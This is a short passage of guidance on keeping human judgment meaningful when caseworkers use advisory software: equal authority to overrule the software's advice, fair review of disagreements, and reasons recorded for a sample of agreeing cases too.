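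- **Authority to overrule:** a caseworker who needs a manager's permission to reject the software's advice, but not to accept it, has less authority than the job title suggests.
- **No automatic penalty for disagreeing:** reviewers should ask whether the decision was reasonable given what the person knew at the time, and apply the same standard to someone who accepted wrong advice as to someone who rejected right advice. A short note of the reasons, written before the outcome is known, protects a careful person from hindsight. If staff have to write such notes only when they disagree, however, agreeing becomes the easier choice, so the organisation should also ask for reasons in a random sample of the cases where they agree.
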